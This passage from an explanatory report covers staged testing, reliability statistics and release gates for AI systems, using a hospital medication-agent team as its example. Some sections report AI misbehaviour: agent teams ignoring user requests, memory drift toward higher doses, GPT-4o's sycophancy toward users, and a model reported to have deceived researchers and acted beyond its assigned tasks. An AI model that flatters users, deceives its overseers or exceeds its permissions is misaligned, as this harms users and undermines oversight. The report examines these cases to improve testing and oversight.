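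This approach requires many more tests if the team can take many forms. With ten optional agents there are 1,024 possible teams, before counting the ways to connect them. Combinatorial testing may not be a safe shortcut, because it assumes that most failures need only a few conditions to occur. Richard and colleagues warn that nobody has validated this assumption for agent teams, where a failure may depend on nine agents all waiting for a tenth. Limiting which teams can form is safer than allowing many and testing a sample of them.

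Component tests are still useful because an agent that misreads kidney results when working alone is unlikely to read them better in a team, and rejecting it early is cheap. But the hospital learns less when an agent passes than when a valve or a dose checker does, so more of the budget should go to testing the whole team.

### Measuring variation first

Testing the whole team is difficult because the same team can behave very differently from one run to the next. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports that a team of programming agents exchanged an average of 31.4 messages per run in one session and 2.0 in another, with the same model and configuration. Results varied much less on jobs that dictated how the agents had to cooperate. If the hospital changes the summary agent's instructions and the team's score rises by five points, it needs to know whether the score sometimes rises that much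 without any change before crediting the new instructions.

Richard and colleagues support this point by citing *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026), which found that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the variation between runs. This finding supports less than Richard and colleagues conclude from it.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared two ways of warning a customer-service agent about earlier failed attempts with giving no warnings. On the first attempt there were no earlier failures to warn about, so one of the methods was identical to giving no warnings, and any difference between the two had to be noise. Over 100 tasks the difference was 10 percentage points, and when they repeated the experiment it was zero. The combined estimate was 5 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 12. Seven of the ten published improvements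 they listed were smaller than 12 points.

The ten results come from eight papers, which used other models, other tasks and sometimes other measures. None of the results was compared with the variation in its own experiment. The noise also depends on the setting, and was close to zero in a small trial with airline customers. The limit of 12 points reflects the number of tasks as well as the agents' inconsistency, so a larger experiment could detect a smaller improvement. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy say that their comparison is "not a verdict" on the ten designs. It shows only that seven of the ten improvements would be hard to distinguish from noise in an experiment like theirs.

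Their own experience is better evidence for measuring variation first. One way of delivering warnings beat the other by 18 points in the first round, a statistically significant difference even after correction for multiple comparisons, but lost by 3 points in the second. They calculate that reliably detecting a 5-point improvement would take about 1,000 tasks, each attempted under both arrangements, while a 20-point improvement would take about 60. The hospital can start by running the unchanged team on the same cases on two different days and treating the difference in results as a rough guide to the smallest change worth discussing.

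### Limits enforced during operation

Even if testers can't predict everything a team of agents will do, the hospital can block some of the actions the team must never take. Richard and colleagues describe rules that ordinary software checks just before an agent's output becomes an action. The dose checker already works this way. It refuses an excessive dose whichever agent proposed it and however the team arrived at it. Because the checker follows fixed rules, its own test results remain valid after assembly, which restores composability for this one property, provided that the checker receives correct information and the agents can't bypass it.

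Paliskara and colleagues tested two limits of this kind on personal-assistant runs in which the team of agents had ignored the user's request. One limit allowed only a designated lead agent to place the order. The other prevented any agent from placing it while messages were unread.

| Change made before the rerun | Opus 5 honoured the request | Sonnet 5 honoured the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
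| Only the lead may order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No ordering with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

The first row matters because many failed runs succeed on a second attempt without any help. Compared with an unaided second attempt, blocking orders while messages were unread added about 28 points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5, but restricting orders to a lead added almost nothing. Yet a lead agent had improved the results when users shared a computing budget. A limit helps if it prevents the failure that a particular team tends to have, so testers have to find that failure before testing the limit with the team.

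Limits also work only for rules that someone can state precisely. Software can detect an unread message or an excessive dose, but it can't easily detect that a treatment plan makes no sense. A team may reach a bad result through steps that each obey the rules, as OpenAI's long-running model did. Every limit can also block something useful. If agents keep messaging each other, the rule about unread messages could delay an urgent antibiotic, so the hospital would need an exception that a pharmacist can invoke.

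### Evidence with an expiry date

Test results normally remain valid until somebody changes the system, but agents can change without a declared update. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that maintains a picture of nearby ships and passes it from one watch to the next, along with its own inferences, which the officer taking over can't tell from observations. What the system has remembered now affects what it does, but the software is still the version that passed its tests, so nothing prompts anyone to repeat them.

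The same could happen to the drug agent. If one consultant often raises its proposed doses, the agent might store this as a preference and, after six weeks, start proposing higher doses for all of that consultant's patients. Tools can also change without notice, for example when the supplier of a drug database rewrites its entries.

Research on this problem is thin. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems by their main concern. It counts 105 on behaviour, such as whether an agent completes its task acceptably, and only 14 on whether results stay valid over time. The study doesn't assess the papers' quality, and a single reviewer chose which to include. The researchers searched for words such as "drift" in only one of their five databases, so they may have missed relevant work. Even so, the difference is large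 enough that the general picture is probably right.

One reply is to give the evidence an expiry date, after which the hospital may not rely on it without new tests. The date is a safeguard against changes that nobody notices, since a visible change, such as a new tool or agent, should invalidate the affected results at once. Burugupalli and colleagues tie the triggers for revalidation to the risk of each use, so a team of agents that orders medicines would have to renew its evidence sooner than one that drafts the ward's newsletter.

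Nobody knows how long the expiry period should be. Richard and colleagues list the amount of change that should trigger revalidation among the main unsolved problems. The hospital can collect some evidence by keeping a frozen copy of the team, with the memory it had when it passed its tests. Each week, the hospital gives both versions the same sample of recent cases, without carrying out the copy's orders. If the two versions differ by more than the frozen copy normally varies between runs on the same cases, the working team's behaviour has changed. The hospital could start with an expiry period of a month and lengthen it if the versions stay close.

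A difference between the working team and the copy doesn't mean that the working team has become worse. Its memory is supposed to help it, so a pharmacist has to judge which version's orders are better without knowing which version wrote them. The hospital must also keep the same copy throughout, because if it replaces the copy every month with the latest version, a slow drift towards higher doses will never look large. The staff are part of the system too, and the comparison can't show how they have changed, for example by coming to trust the team.

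Erasing the memory every night would restore the tested state, but it would also remove much of the reason for having a memory. A compromise is to let the agents store facts about patients while keeping their instructions and permissions fixed. Testers can also start some tests with several weeks of memory from the trial. They should also test whether a correction reaches every agent. For example, they could give the team a false penicillin allergy for an invented patient, let the team work for a day, and then delete the entry. If the drug agent still avoids penicillin for that patient the next morning, a copy of the false allergy remains somewhere in the team.

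## How much testing each stage needs and how to combine the results

If the hospital deletes a false allergy once and it disappears from every agent's memory, that is little reassurance, because a fault that leaves a copy behind one time in three would probably have gone unnoticed. Statistics can show how many more runs are needed. The number is often practical for failure rates of about one in a thousand, but testing for disasters that must almost never happen can take centuries, so the team has to rely partly on evidence from earlier stages.

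### The zero-failure rule

The simplest plan is to run a fixed number of trials and accept the system only if none of them fails. If every trial has the same chance *p* of failing and the trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team chooses *n* so that a system with a failure rate of *p* or worse would rarely pass. At a confidence level *C* of 95%, such a system may pass at most 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ must be no greater than 1 − *C*. Solving for *n* gives:

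*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the team needs 299 trials without a failure, which is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1 rounded up. For 0.1%, it needs 2,995. At this confidence level, the number of trials is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate *p*.

For the hospital's medication assistant, a trial is one order going through the whole chain, and a failure is a seriously harmful order that neither the dose checker nor the pharmacist stops. Suppose the two trial wards produce 150 orders a day, and a test computer can process one order a second with a simulated pharmacist.

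| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean orders needed | Time on the computer | Time on the wards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 | 299 | 5 minutes | 2 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes | 20 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 hours | 200 days |
| Fewer than 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 35 days | 55 years |

The orders must be a representative sample of those the assistant will handle, and the claim covers only the kinds of patient in the sample. If a tenth of the 2,995 orders are for children, the hospital has about 300 clean orders for children. That supports a claim of only 1 in 100 for children, compared with 1 in 1,000 for all patients.

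A clean order also counts as evidence only if reviewers would have noticed a failure. If they spot 80% of seriously harmful orders, the hospital needs 373 apparently clean orders to support the 1% claim.

The rule can fail good systems. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 orders has a tenth of the failure rate the 1% claim allows, but it has only a 74% chance of getting through 299 orders without a failure. The hospital can instead plan a longer test that allows one failure in 473 orders, or two in 628. With one failure allowed, the same assistant has a 92% chance of passing.

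The team has to choose between these plans in advance. If it starts with 299 orders and extends the test to 473 only after seeing a failure, an assistant with a 1% failure rate gets two chances to pass, and passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A system that passes a test at 95% confidence doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, though people often assume it does. Suppose suppliers submit 100 assistants, 90 bad ones with a failure rate of 1% and ten good ones with a rate of 0.1%. On average, between four and five of the bad ones and about seven of the good ones would pass 299 trials, so more than a third of those that passed would be bad. To work out the chance that a particular system is good, the hospital also needs information about it from before the test.

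### Driving deaths

The best-known use of the rule is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND that treats each mile as a trial and each death as a failure. The United States had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

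That is the best case. If deaths do occur and testers want to estimate their rate to within 20%, they need to observe about 96 of them. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are far more common, so a few million miles can be enough to test claims about them. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't drive enough test miles before selling the cars to demonstrate their safety with respect to deaths.

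Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo has nearly covered the distance. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that Waymo has driven 271 million miles without a human driver. This doesn't contradict Kalra and Paddock, because Waymo drove those miles while running a taxi service. The mileage also doesn't establish the claim about deaths, for several reasons.

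The 275 million miles must be free of deaths, but Waymo's published safety comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Its figures imply about three such crashes in 220.6 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 50. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes motorways and motorcycles, and Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the national rate has varied between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, which would put the requirement between 214 and 272 million miles.

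The miles also come from more than one version of the system. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) finds three software versions in Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 alone.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. In Atlanta, Waymo had 86% fewer crashes with injuries than its human benchmark, and 5.4 million miles were enough to make the difference statistically significant. This fits Kalra and Paddock's estimate of a few million miles. Deaths have probably fallen too, but not necessarily by a similar amount, because a rare kind of crash could kill people without adding much to the injury count.

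### Failures too rare to test for

Civil aviation has a far stricter requirement than driving, commonly fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

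Testers cannot directly verify extremely low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

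Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by calculating how long a system is likely to keep running after a period without failure. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the system and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is a 50% chance of 1,000 more, but only a 1% chance of 99,000 more. The observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours to have a 50% chance of seeing a billion more.

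Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap. In data from a command and control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later fixes remove less of the risk. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the most direct way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the system for another long period without failure.

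Systems that work slowly but can be tested quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and testers can try one every tenth of a second, the expected test time for their one-in-a-billion requirement falls to 16 days. A flight control computer can't benefit, because it already handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use. The dose checker might benefit, because the wards send it 150 orders a day and a computer could send it thousands a second, provided that the testers know the right answer to each one. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all of them.

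### Counting evidence from earlier stages

By the time the assistant reaches the wards, the hospital has thousands of results from earlier stages. The most obvious way to use them is to add up the failure rates of the parts. Suppose component tests show that the checker, the interface and the record each mishandle fewer than one order in 1,000, with 95% confidence in each claim. If nothing else can go wrong, fewer than three orders in 1,000 will fail. Confidence in that total may be as low as 85%, because any of the three claims could be wrong.

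Littlewood and Strigini note that such sums have worked well as a design aid for mechanical and electronic systems. But engineers usually base the model on the design, so it leaves out whatever the designers overlooked. The hospital's sum, for example, has no term for faults in the connections between parts.

Bayesian statistics offers another way to combine results. The hospital starts with a prior, which describes how plausible it considers each failure rate before the trial. It then updates the prior with each result. Under a uniform prior, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. After *n* clean orders, the chance that the true rate is below *p* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺¹. The uniform prior has the same effect as one extra clean order, so 298 clean orders support the 1% claim instead of 299.

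Suppose the assistant has also completed 1,000 simulated orders without a failure. The hospital might decide to count ten simulated orders as one real order and credit the simulation with 100 clean trials, which leaves 198 to complete on the wards.

The figure of one-tenth needs its own evidence. Suppose the assistant has a 1% failure rate, and every failure comes from something that the simulated ward leaves out, such as late corrections from the laboratory. The assistant will pass all 1,000 simulated orders. It then has a 14% chance of getting through 198 real ones without a failure, instead of the 5% that the hospital thinks it is accepting. Any fixed exchange rate would also let enough simulated orders replace the ward trial completely, which is absurd. At one-tenth, 2,980 would be enough, and they take less than an hour on the test computer.

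The credit should therefore have a ceiling based on how well the simulator reproduces real failures. Comparing simulated and real runs, as Fremont and colleagues did for a car, provides some of this evidence. The hospital could also take failures from the silent trial and from earlier versions of the assistant and check how many recur on the simulated ward. No formula converts this evidence into an exact credit such as one-tenth, so it helps to report the result for several values. A credit of one-twentieth leaves 248 real orders, and one-fifth leaves 98. If the decision to go ahead depends on which value is right, the simulation isn't enough to make that decision.

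### Conservative Bayesian methods

The uniform prior is a strong assumption, since it gives a 50% failure rate as much weight as a rate near zero. When testers see no failures, the choice of prior can determine the conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which doesn't require a complete prior.

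The assessor states only what the earlier evidence can justify, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal. Many different priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the weakest conclusion. If no trial has failed, the worst case is that the rate is either exactly at the goal, *ε*, or just above the limit that the test is supposed to rule out, *p*. With a prior confidence of *θ* in the goal, the lowest confidence in the claim after *n* clean trials is:

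*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

If the hospital wants to show that fewer than 1% of orders fail, and the developers aimed for 0.1%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Prior confidence that the assistant meets the 0.1% goal | Clean orders needed for 95% confidence in the 1% claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for driving deaths. An assessor with 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. An assessor with 10% prior confidence needs 476 million.

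The last row of the table shows the risk of relying on prior confidence, because an assessor who is already 95% sure needs no trial at all. Littlewood and Strigini offer a way to judge whether such confidence is reasonable. If a developer's last *n* products all met their targets, and the assessor knew nothing beforehand, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The developer would need eight successes out of eight to justify 90% confidence, and 18 out of 18 to justify 95%. Even these figures are probably generous, since the new product may differ from the old ones in an important way.

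A single failure can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Suppose the hospital is 90% confident before the trial that the assistant meets the goal, and assumes that no assistant could do better than one failure in 100,000 orders. If the assistant fails on one order in the trial, the hospital needs to test 764 orders in total instead of 83. In the worst case, an assistant that meets the goal would hardly ever fail, so the failure is strong evidence that this one doesn't meet it.

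The hospital should also log whether the checker missed an overdose or refused a good order, because the kind of failure can affect how much confidence later trials justify. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed once can regain confidence after enough clean trials. In one scenario, an assessor who also knows which kind of failure occurred can never regain it, because the prior allows for a good monitor that almost never makes that mistake. Leaving out the detail made the conclusion too optimistic, even though the method was cautious. The hospital should therefore also look for evidence of how often a good checker makes each mistake.

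### Shared blind spots

If stages catch faults independently of each other, the share of faults left after all of them is the product of the shares that each stage misses. With four stages that each catch 60% of the faults that reach them, 40% remain after the first stage and 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, after the fourth.

Suppose instead that no stage can detect 10% of the faults, and each stage catches two-thirds of the rest. The first stage still catches 60% of all faults, so its results look the same.

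| Faults remaining after | Independent stages | 10% of faults invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Stage 2 | 16% | 20% |
| Stage 3 | 6.4% | 13.3% |
| Stage 4 | 2.6% | 11.1% |

More than four times as many faults remain at the end, and extra stages of the same kind can never bring the figure below 10%.

Blind spots often come from shared material. If the hospital's drug table gives a limit in the wrong unit, and the checker's tests, the simulated ward and the reviewers' answer key all use that table, the same overdose will pass every stage. A team that works from one incomplete hazard list has the same problem.

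Comparing the stages won't necessarily reveal the blind spot. Two test teams can examine the same version separately and estimate the total number of faults from how many they both find, much as biologists estimate an animal population by marking and recapturing animals. With 100 faults and the blind spot above, each team would find about 60, with 40 in common. The standard estimate is 60 × 60 / 40, or 90 faults, which omits the ten that neither team can see.

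The multiplication can go wrong even if no fault is invisible. Suppose half the faults are easy and half are hard, and every stage catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. The first stage again catches 60%, but 12% remain after the fourth, nearly all of them hard. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about programs that separate teams write for the same task. Even if the teams work independently, an input that makes one program fail is likely to be a difficult one, so the others are more likely to fail on it too.

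Experiments suggest that different versions of a program don't fail independently. In one described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. When programs are very reliable, testing can't detect this dependence. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence implies a joint failure about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, joint failures would be 1,000 times as frequent as expected, yet 100 years of testing would probably show none.

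The hospital can respond by making the stages differ in ways that matter. It could have a pharmacist from elsewhere write some of the test cases, take drug limits from a second source, and ask reviewers to judge orders without seeing the checker's answer. But it can't assume these changes will help by a particular amount. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that using different versions of a program improves reliability, but no agreement on how much.

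### Trials that are not independent

Counting trials can also overstate the evidence within a single stage. Suppose the 299 clean orders and one more come from 30 patients, with ten orders each. If the assistant's errors depend on something that stays the same throughout a patient's stay, such as an unusual way of writing the notes, a patient's ten orders either all go well or all fail. The hospital then has only 30 independent trials, enough to support the claim that the assistant fails for fewer than 9.5% of patients.

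Failures can also cluster in time, for example when a slow laboratory leaves the assistant working from old results all afternoon. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes clustering with one extra quantity, the chance that an order fails when the previous one did. In a simple model, if that chance is 50%, the hospital needs 591 consecutive clean orders instead of 299 to support the 1% claim. If it is 90%, so that failures come in runs of ten on average, the hospital needs 2,956. The overall failure rate is the same in each case, but the failures come in fewer runs, so testing is more likely to miss them.

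Salako and Muhammad say that independence is "only approximate, at best" for successive decisions by the same system. The hospital can reduce this problem by spreading the trial over more patients, shifts and weeks, and by reporting the number of patients as well as the number of orders. Running the same ten cases 30 times each helps measure how much a language model's output varies, but gives little evidence about how the model would handle other cases.

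### Counting again after a change

The zero-failure rule assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, so the results of a failure-free trial on two surgical wards don't automatically apply to a children's ward or to a new version of the language model.

Restarting the test count from zero after a small change wastes evidence, while keeping the full count assumes that the new version is at least as good as the old. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing is needed depending on the assessor's confidence in that assumption. In their example, an old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse, about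 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident, and about 170 million at 80%. In the hospital example with 90% prior confidence, where the old assistant needed 83 clean orders, a new version needs 0, 24 and 218 clean orders at the same three confidence levels.

A new version could need more testing than the old one did because the old version started with 90% confidence that it met a demanding goal, while the new one starts with only an 80% belief that it is no worse. If the hospital has separate evidence that the new version meets the goal, such as fresh component tests, it can assess that version directly and may need fewer orders.

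Another approach is to predict safe operation only for a limited period and extend that period as evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on this method, called "confidence bootstrapping". With a uniform prior, the chance that the next *m* orders are all clean after *n* clean ones is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 2,995 clean orders, or 20 days on two wards, the hospital could be about 95% confident that the next day would be clean and 50% confident that the next 20 would be. Better prior evidence would lengthen those periods. Adding a third ward would shorten them, because the same number of orders would arrive in less time.

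## Deciding whether to proceed, repeat a stage or stop

After 2,995 clean orders on two wards, the hospital can reasonably expect the next day there to be clean as well. Somebody still has to decide, at a gate, what the assistant may do next. Passing the gate should permit one stated step, such as adding a ward, under conditions like those of the test.

### What a pass permits

A permission can grow in three ways. More people can use the system. The system can gain authority, for example when nurses may act on its orders without a second check. Its exposure can also increase if it runs for longer, handles riskier drugs or reaches more of the hospital's computers. Increasing one at a time is safest, for the same reason that engineers join parts a few at a time. If the hospital adds a ward and drops the second check in the same week, and errors then rise, nobody will know which change to reverse.

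| Stage passed | Permission earned | Still not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Component verification | Connect the part to others on a test computer | Live data |
| Integration testing | Run the whole system with invented patients | Any link to the live pharmacy |
| System testing | Silent trial on two wards | Showing proposals to ward staff |
| Silent trial | Supervised use on those wards | Acting on an order without the second check |
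| Supervised use | Limited use for adults on those wards, without the second check | Children, and drugs outside the trial |
| Limited use | One more ward of the same kind, for a fixed period | Any other kind of ward |

The written permission should state which version, wards and patients it covers, when it ends, and what would end it early. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly has the company record why it accepts a model's remaining risks, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may stop holding. For the hospital, one such condition might be a month in which temporary pharmacists cover half the shifts.

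If the assistant fails, the team should normally change something before it repeats the stage. Otherwise, a bad system with a 5% chance of passing a single test has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Sometimes the test was at fault, but then the team should be able to say what was wrong with it before anyone sees the second result.

Stopping makes sense when nobody can fix the fault at a reasonable cost, or when nobody can design a test that would settle the question. Stopping doesn't always mean scrapping the system. The hospital could keep the second check permanently and accept that the assistant will save less time than its supplier promised.

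### Criteria fixed in advance

Criteria fixed in advance stop teams from choosing a convenient threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, explains that in AI companies' safety policies these criteria were also partly meant to create urgency. If a company has declared that it isn't safe to train a model with a certain capability until certain safeguards exist, it has a strong incentive to build them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development among the features the companies' policies share.

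OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) committed the company to halt further development if a model's hacking ability reached the "Critical" level, until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused part of the training of its newest model for two weeks, and that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, it also called its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. By November, it had rated two further models Critical, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and both are now public.

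So the threshold seems to have forced the company to act, but the company set the conditions for proceeding only when the models were already near or past the threshold. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this gap exists across the whole industry. Its author searched company policies and related research with an AI model's help. The author found numbers that companies had committed to in advance for how capable a model must be before they act, but none that defined a sufficient safeguard. The search could have missed some. If it didn't, companies have set the conditions for stopping in advance, but not the conditions for resuming.

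A company can also withdraw a commitment. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, reports that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold a potentially unsafe model if another company has released one first. One argument for this exception is that withholding a model prevents little harm once a similar one is available elsewhere. But the exception also lets the least careful company lower the standard for everyone, which is roughly what the original policies were supposed to prevent.

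Criteria can still change. If the hospital discovers halfway through that its definition of a serious error leaves out missed doses, it should correct the definition, record who approved the change and what results they had already seen, and apply the corrected definition to a new set of orders.

The default also matters when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold, even without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. If the hospital followed the same approach, it would grant no new permission after an inconclusive trial.

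### Who may veto

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The board committee has more power than the advisory group, which has no veto. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign website about OpenAI's nonprofit duties, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He added that it had asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions.

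In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule for the company's training runs, which would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task.) 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that several senior people, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety argument, and that each should be able to veto the run. The leaders responsible for a run would also answer for its safety argument in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to look for problems before a reviewer does.

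Each extra veto stops more bad systems, but also more good ones. If three people each wrongly reject 10% of good systems, and their mistakes are independent, 27% of good systems will be rejected. The hospital can limit this by requiring anyone who uses a veto to write down the reason and the evidence that would change their mind. The chief pharmacist, a senior nurse and the head of testing would be sensible people to hold vetoes. The manager whose budget depends on the launch date should join the discussion but not be able to overrule the other three.

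### Known faults that pass anyway

A system can pass a gate with a known fault. In the Pentagon's operational tests of 2016, 130 of the 179 significant problems were already known when the tests began. Some reasons for proceeding with a known fault are good. Engineers may not know how serious it is until they see the system in realistic use. A fix may take a year, or may mean repeating tests that the old version passed.

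People also accept faults for worse reasons. Those who accept a fault are often not the ones who will suffer from it, and a fixed test date gives them an incentive to call it minor. Once reviewers at one gate have accepted a fault, reviewers at the next tend to treat it as normal. Someone can also lift a restriction that made the fault tolerable. For example, the hospital might accept that the dose checker replies slowly between eight and nine in the morning because the wards don't use the assistant then. Six months later, a manager unaware of the fault might extend the assistant's hours to include that period.

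Every open fault needs an owner, a deadline and a restriction that software enforces where possible. Reviewers should also consider the faults together, because faults that are minor alone can be dangerous in combination. For example, if a dose checker is slow and the screen displays "no warnings" while waiting for its reply, a pharmacist may approve an unchecked dose.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

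In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company was concerned about users' mental health and emotional over-reliance. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

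The sycophancy probably emerged from the combination of changes in the update. These included better use of feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial when developers tested it individually. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It was therefore essential to test the combined model, which OpenAI did.

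| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests with the power to block a release | No obstacle, but they mostly covered malicious users |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some disliked the change in tone, and some felt the model was "slightly" off |
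| A specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI acted on good scores rather than a vague unease because trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI gave the scores too much weight. The trial with users relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and preferences between answers, which would rise if the model had learned to please people at the expense of good advice. Because user approval had helped train the model and was also used to judge it, the trial was poorly suited to revealing this fault. A larger trial with the same measures would mainly have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

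The weight given to testers' unease should depend on how much more often they are uneasy about faulty updates than about sound ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that one update in ten has a serious hidden fault, and that expert testers are uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. An uneasy reaction then raises the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 31%. Good results on other tests lower that figure only if those tests could have detected the fault. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had worried about updates that turned out well. If they worried about almost every update, their unease would mean little.

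Even 31% doesn't justify cancelling an update, but it does justify a few days of investigation. The team could have asked the testers for examples of what bothered them, written more prompts of the same kind, and had other people compare the old and new answers without knowing which was which. OpenAI describes its choice as whether to withhold the update, but it could also have limited the update to the small group of users while it investigated. The delay would have done very little harm, since few people urgently needed a change in the chatbot's personality.

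OpenAI released the model to everyone on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could recover quickly because it still had that earlier version, which people had used safely enough.

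Afterwards, the company added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to treating deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the trial with users looks good. It also planned an optional early testing phase in some cases, for users who want to give direct feedback. These users could describe problems that a thumbs-up button can't capture, such as "it agrees with everything I say".

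All of this comes from OpenAI's own review, though the review is unusually frank about the decision. Later, in September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. The case shows that OpenAI can hold back a model, but it doesn't show what the company would now do with a vague warning, because these warnings were much clearer than a feeling that something was off.

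### Gates at Waymo, OpenAI and Anthropic

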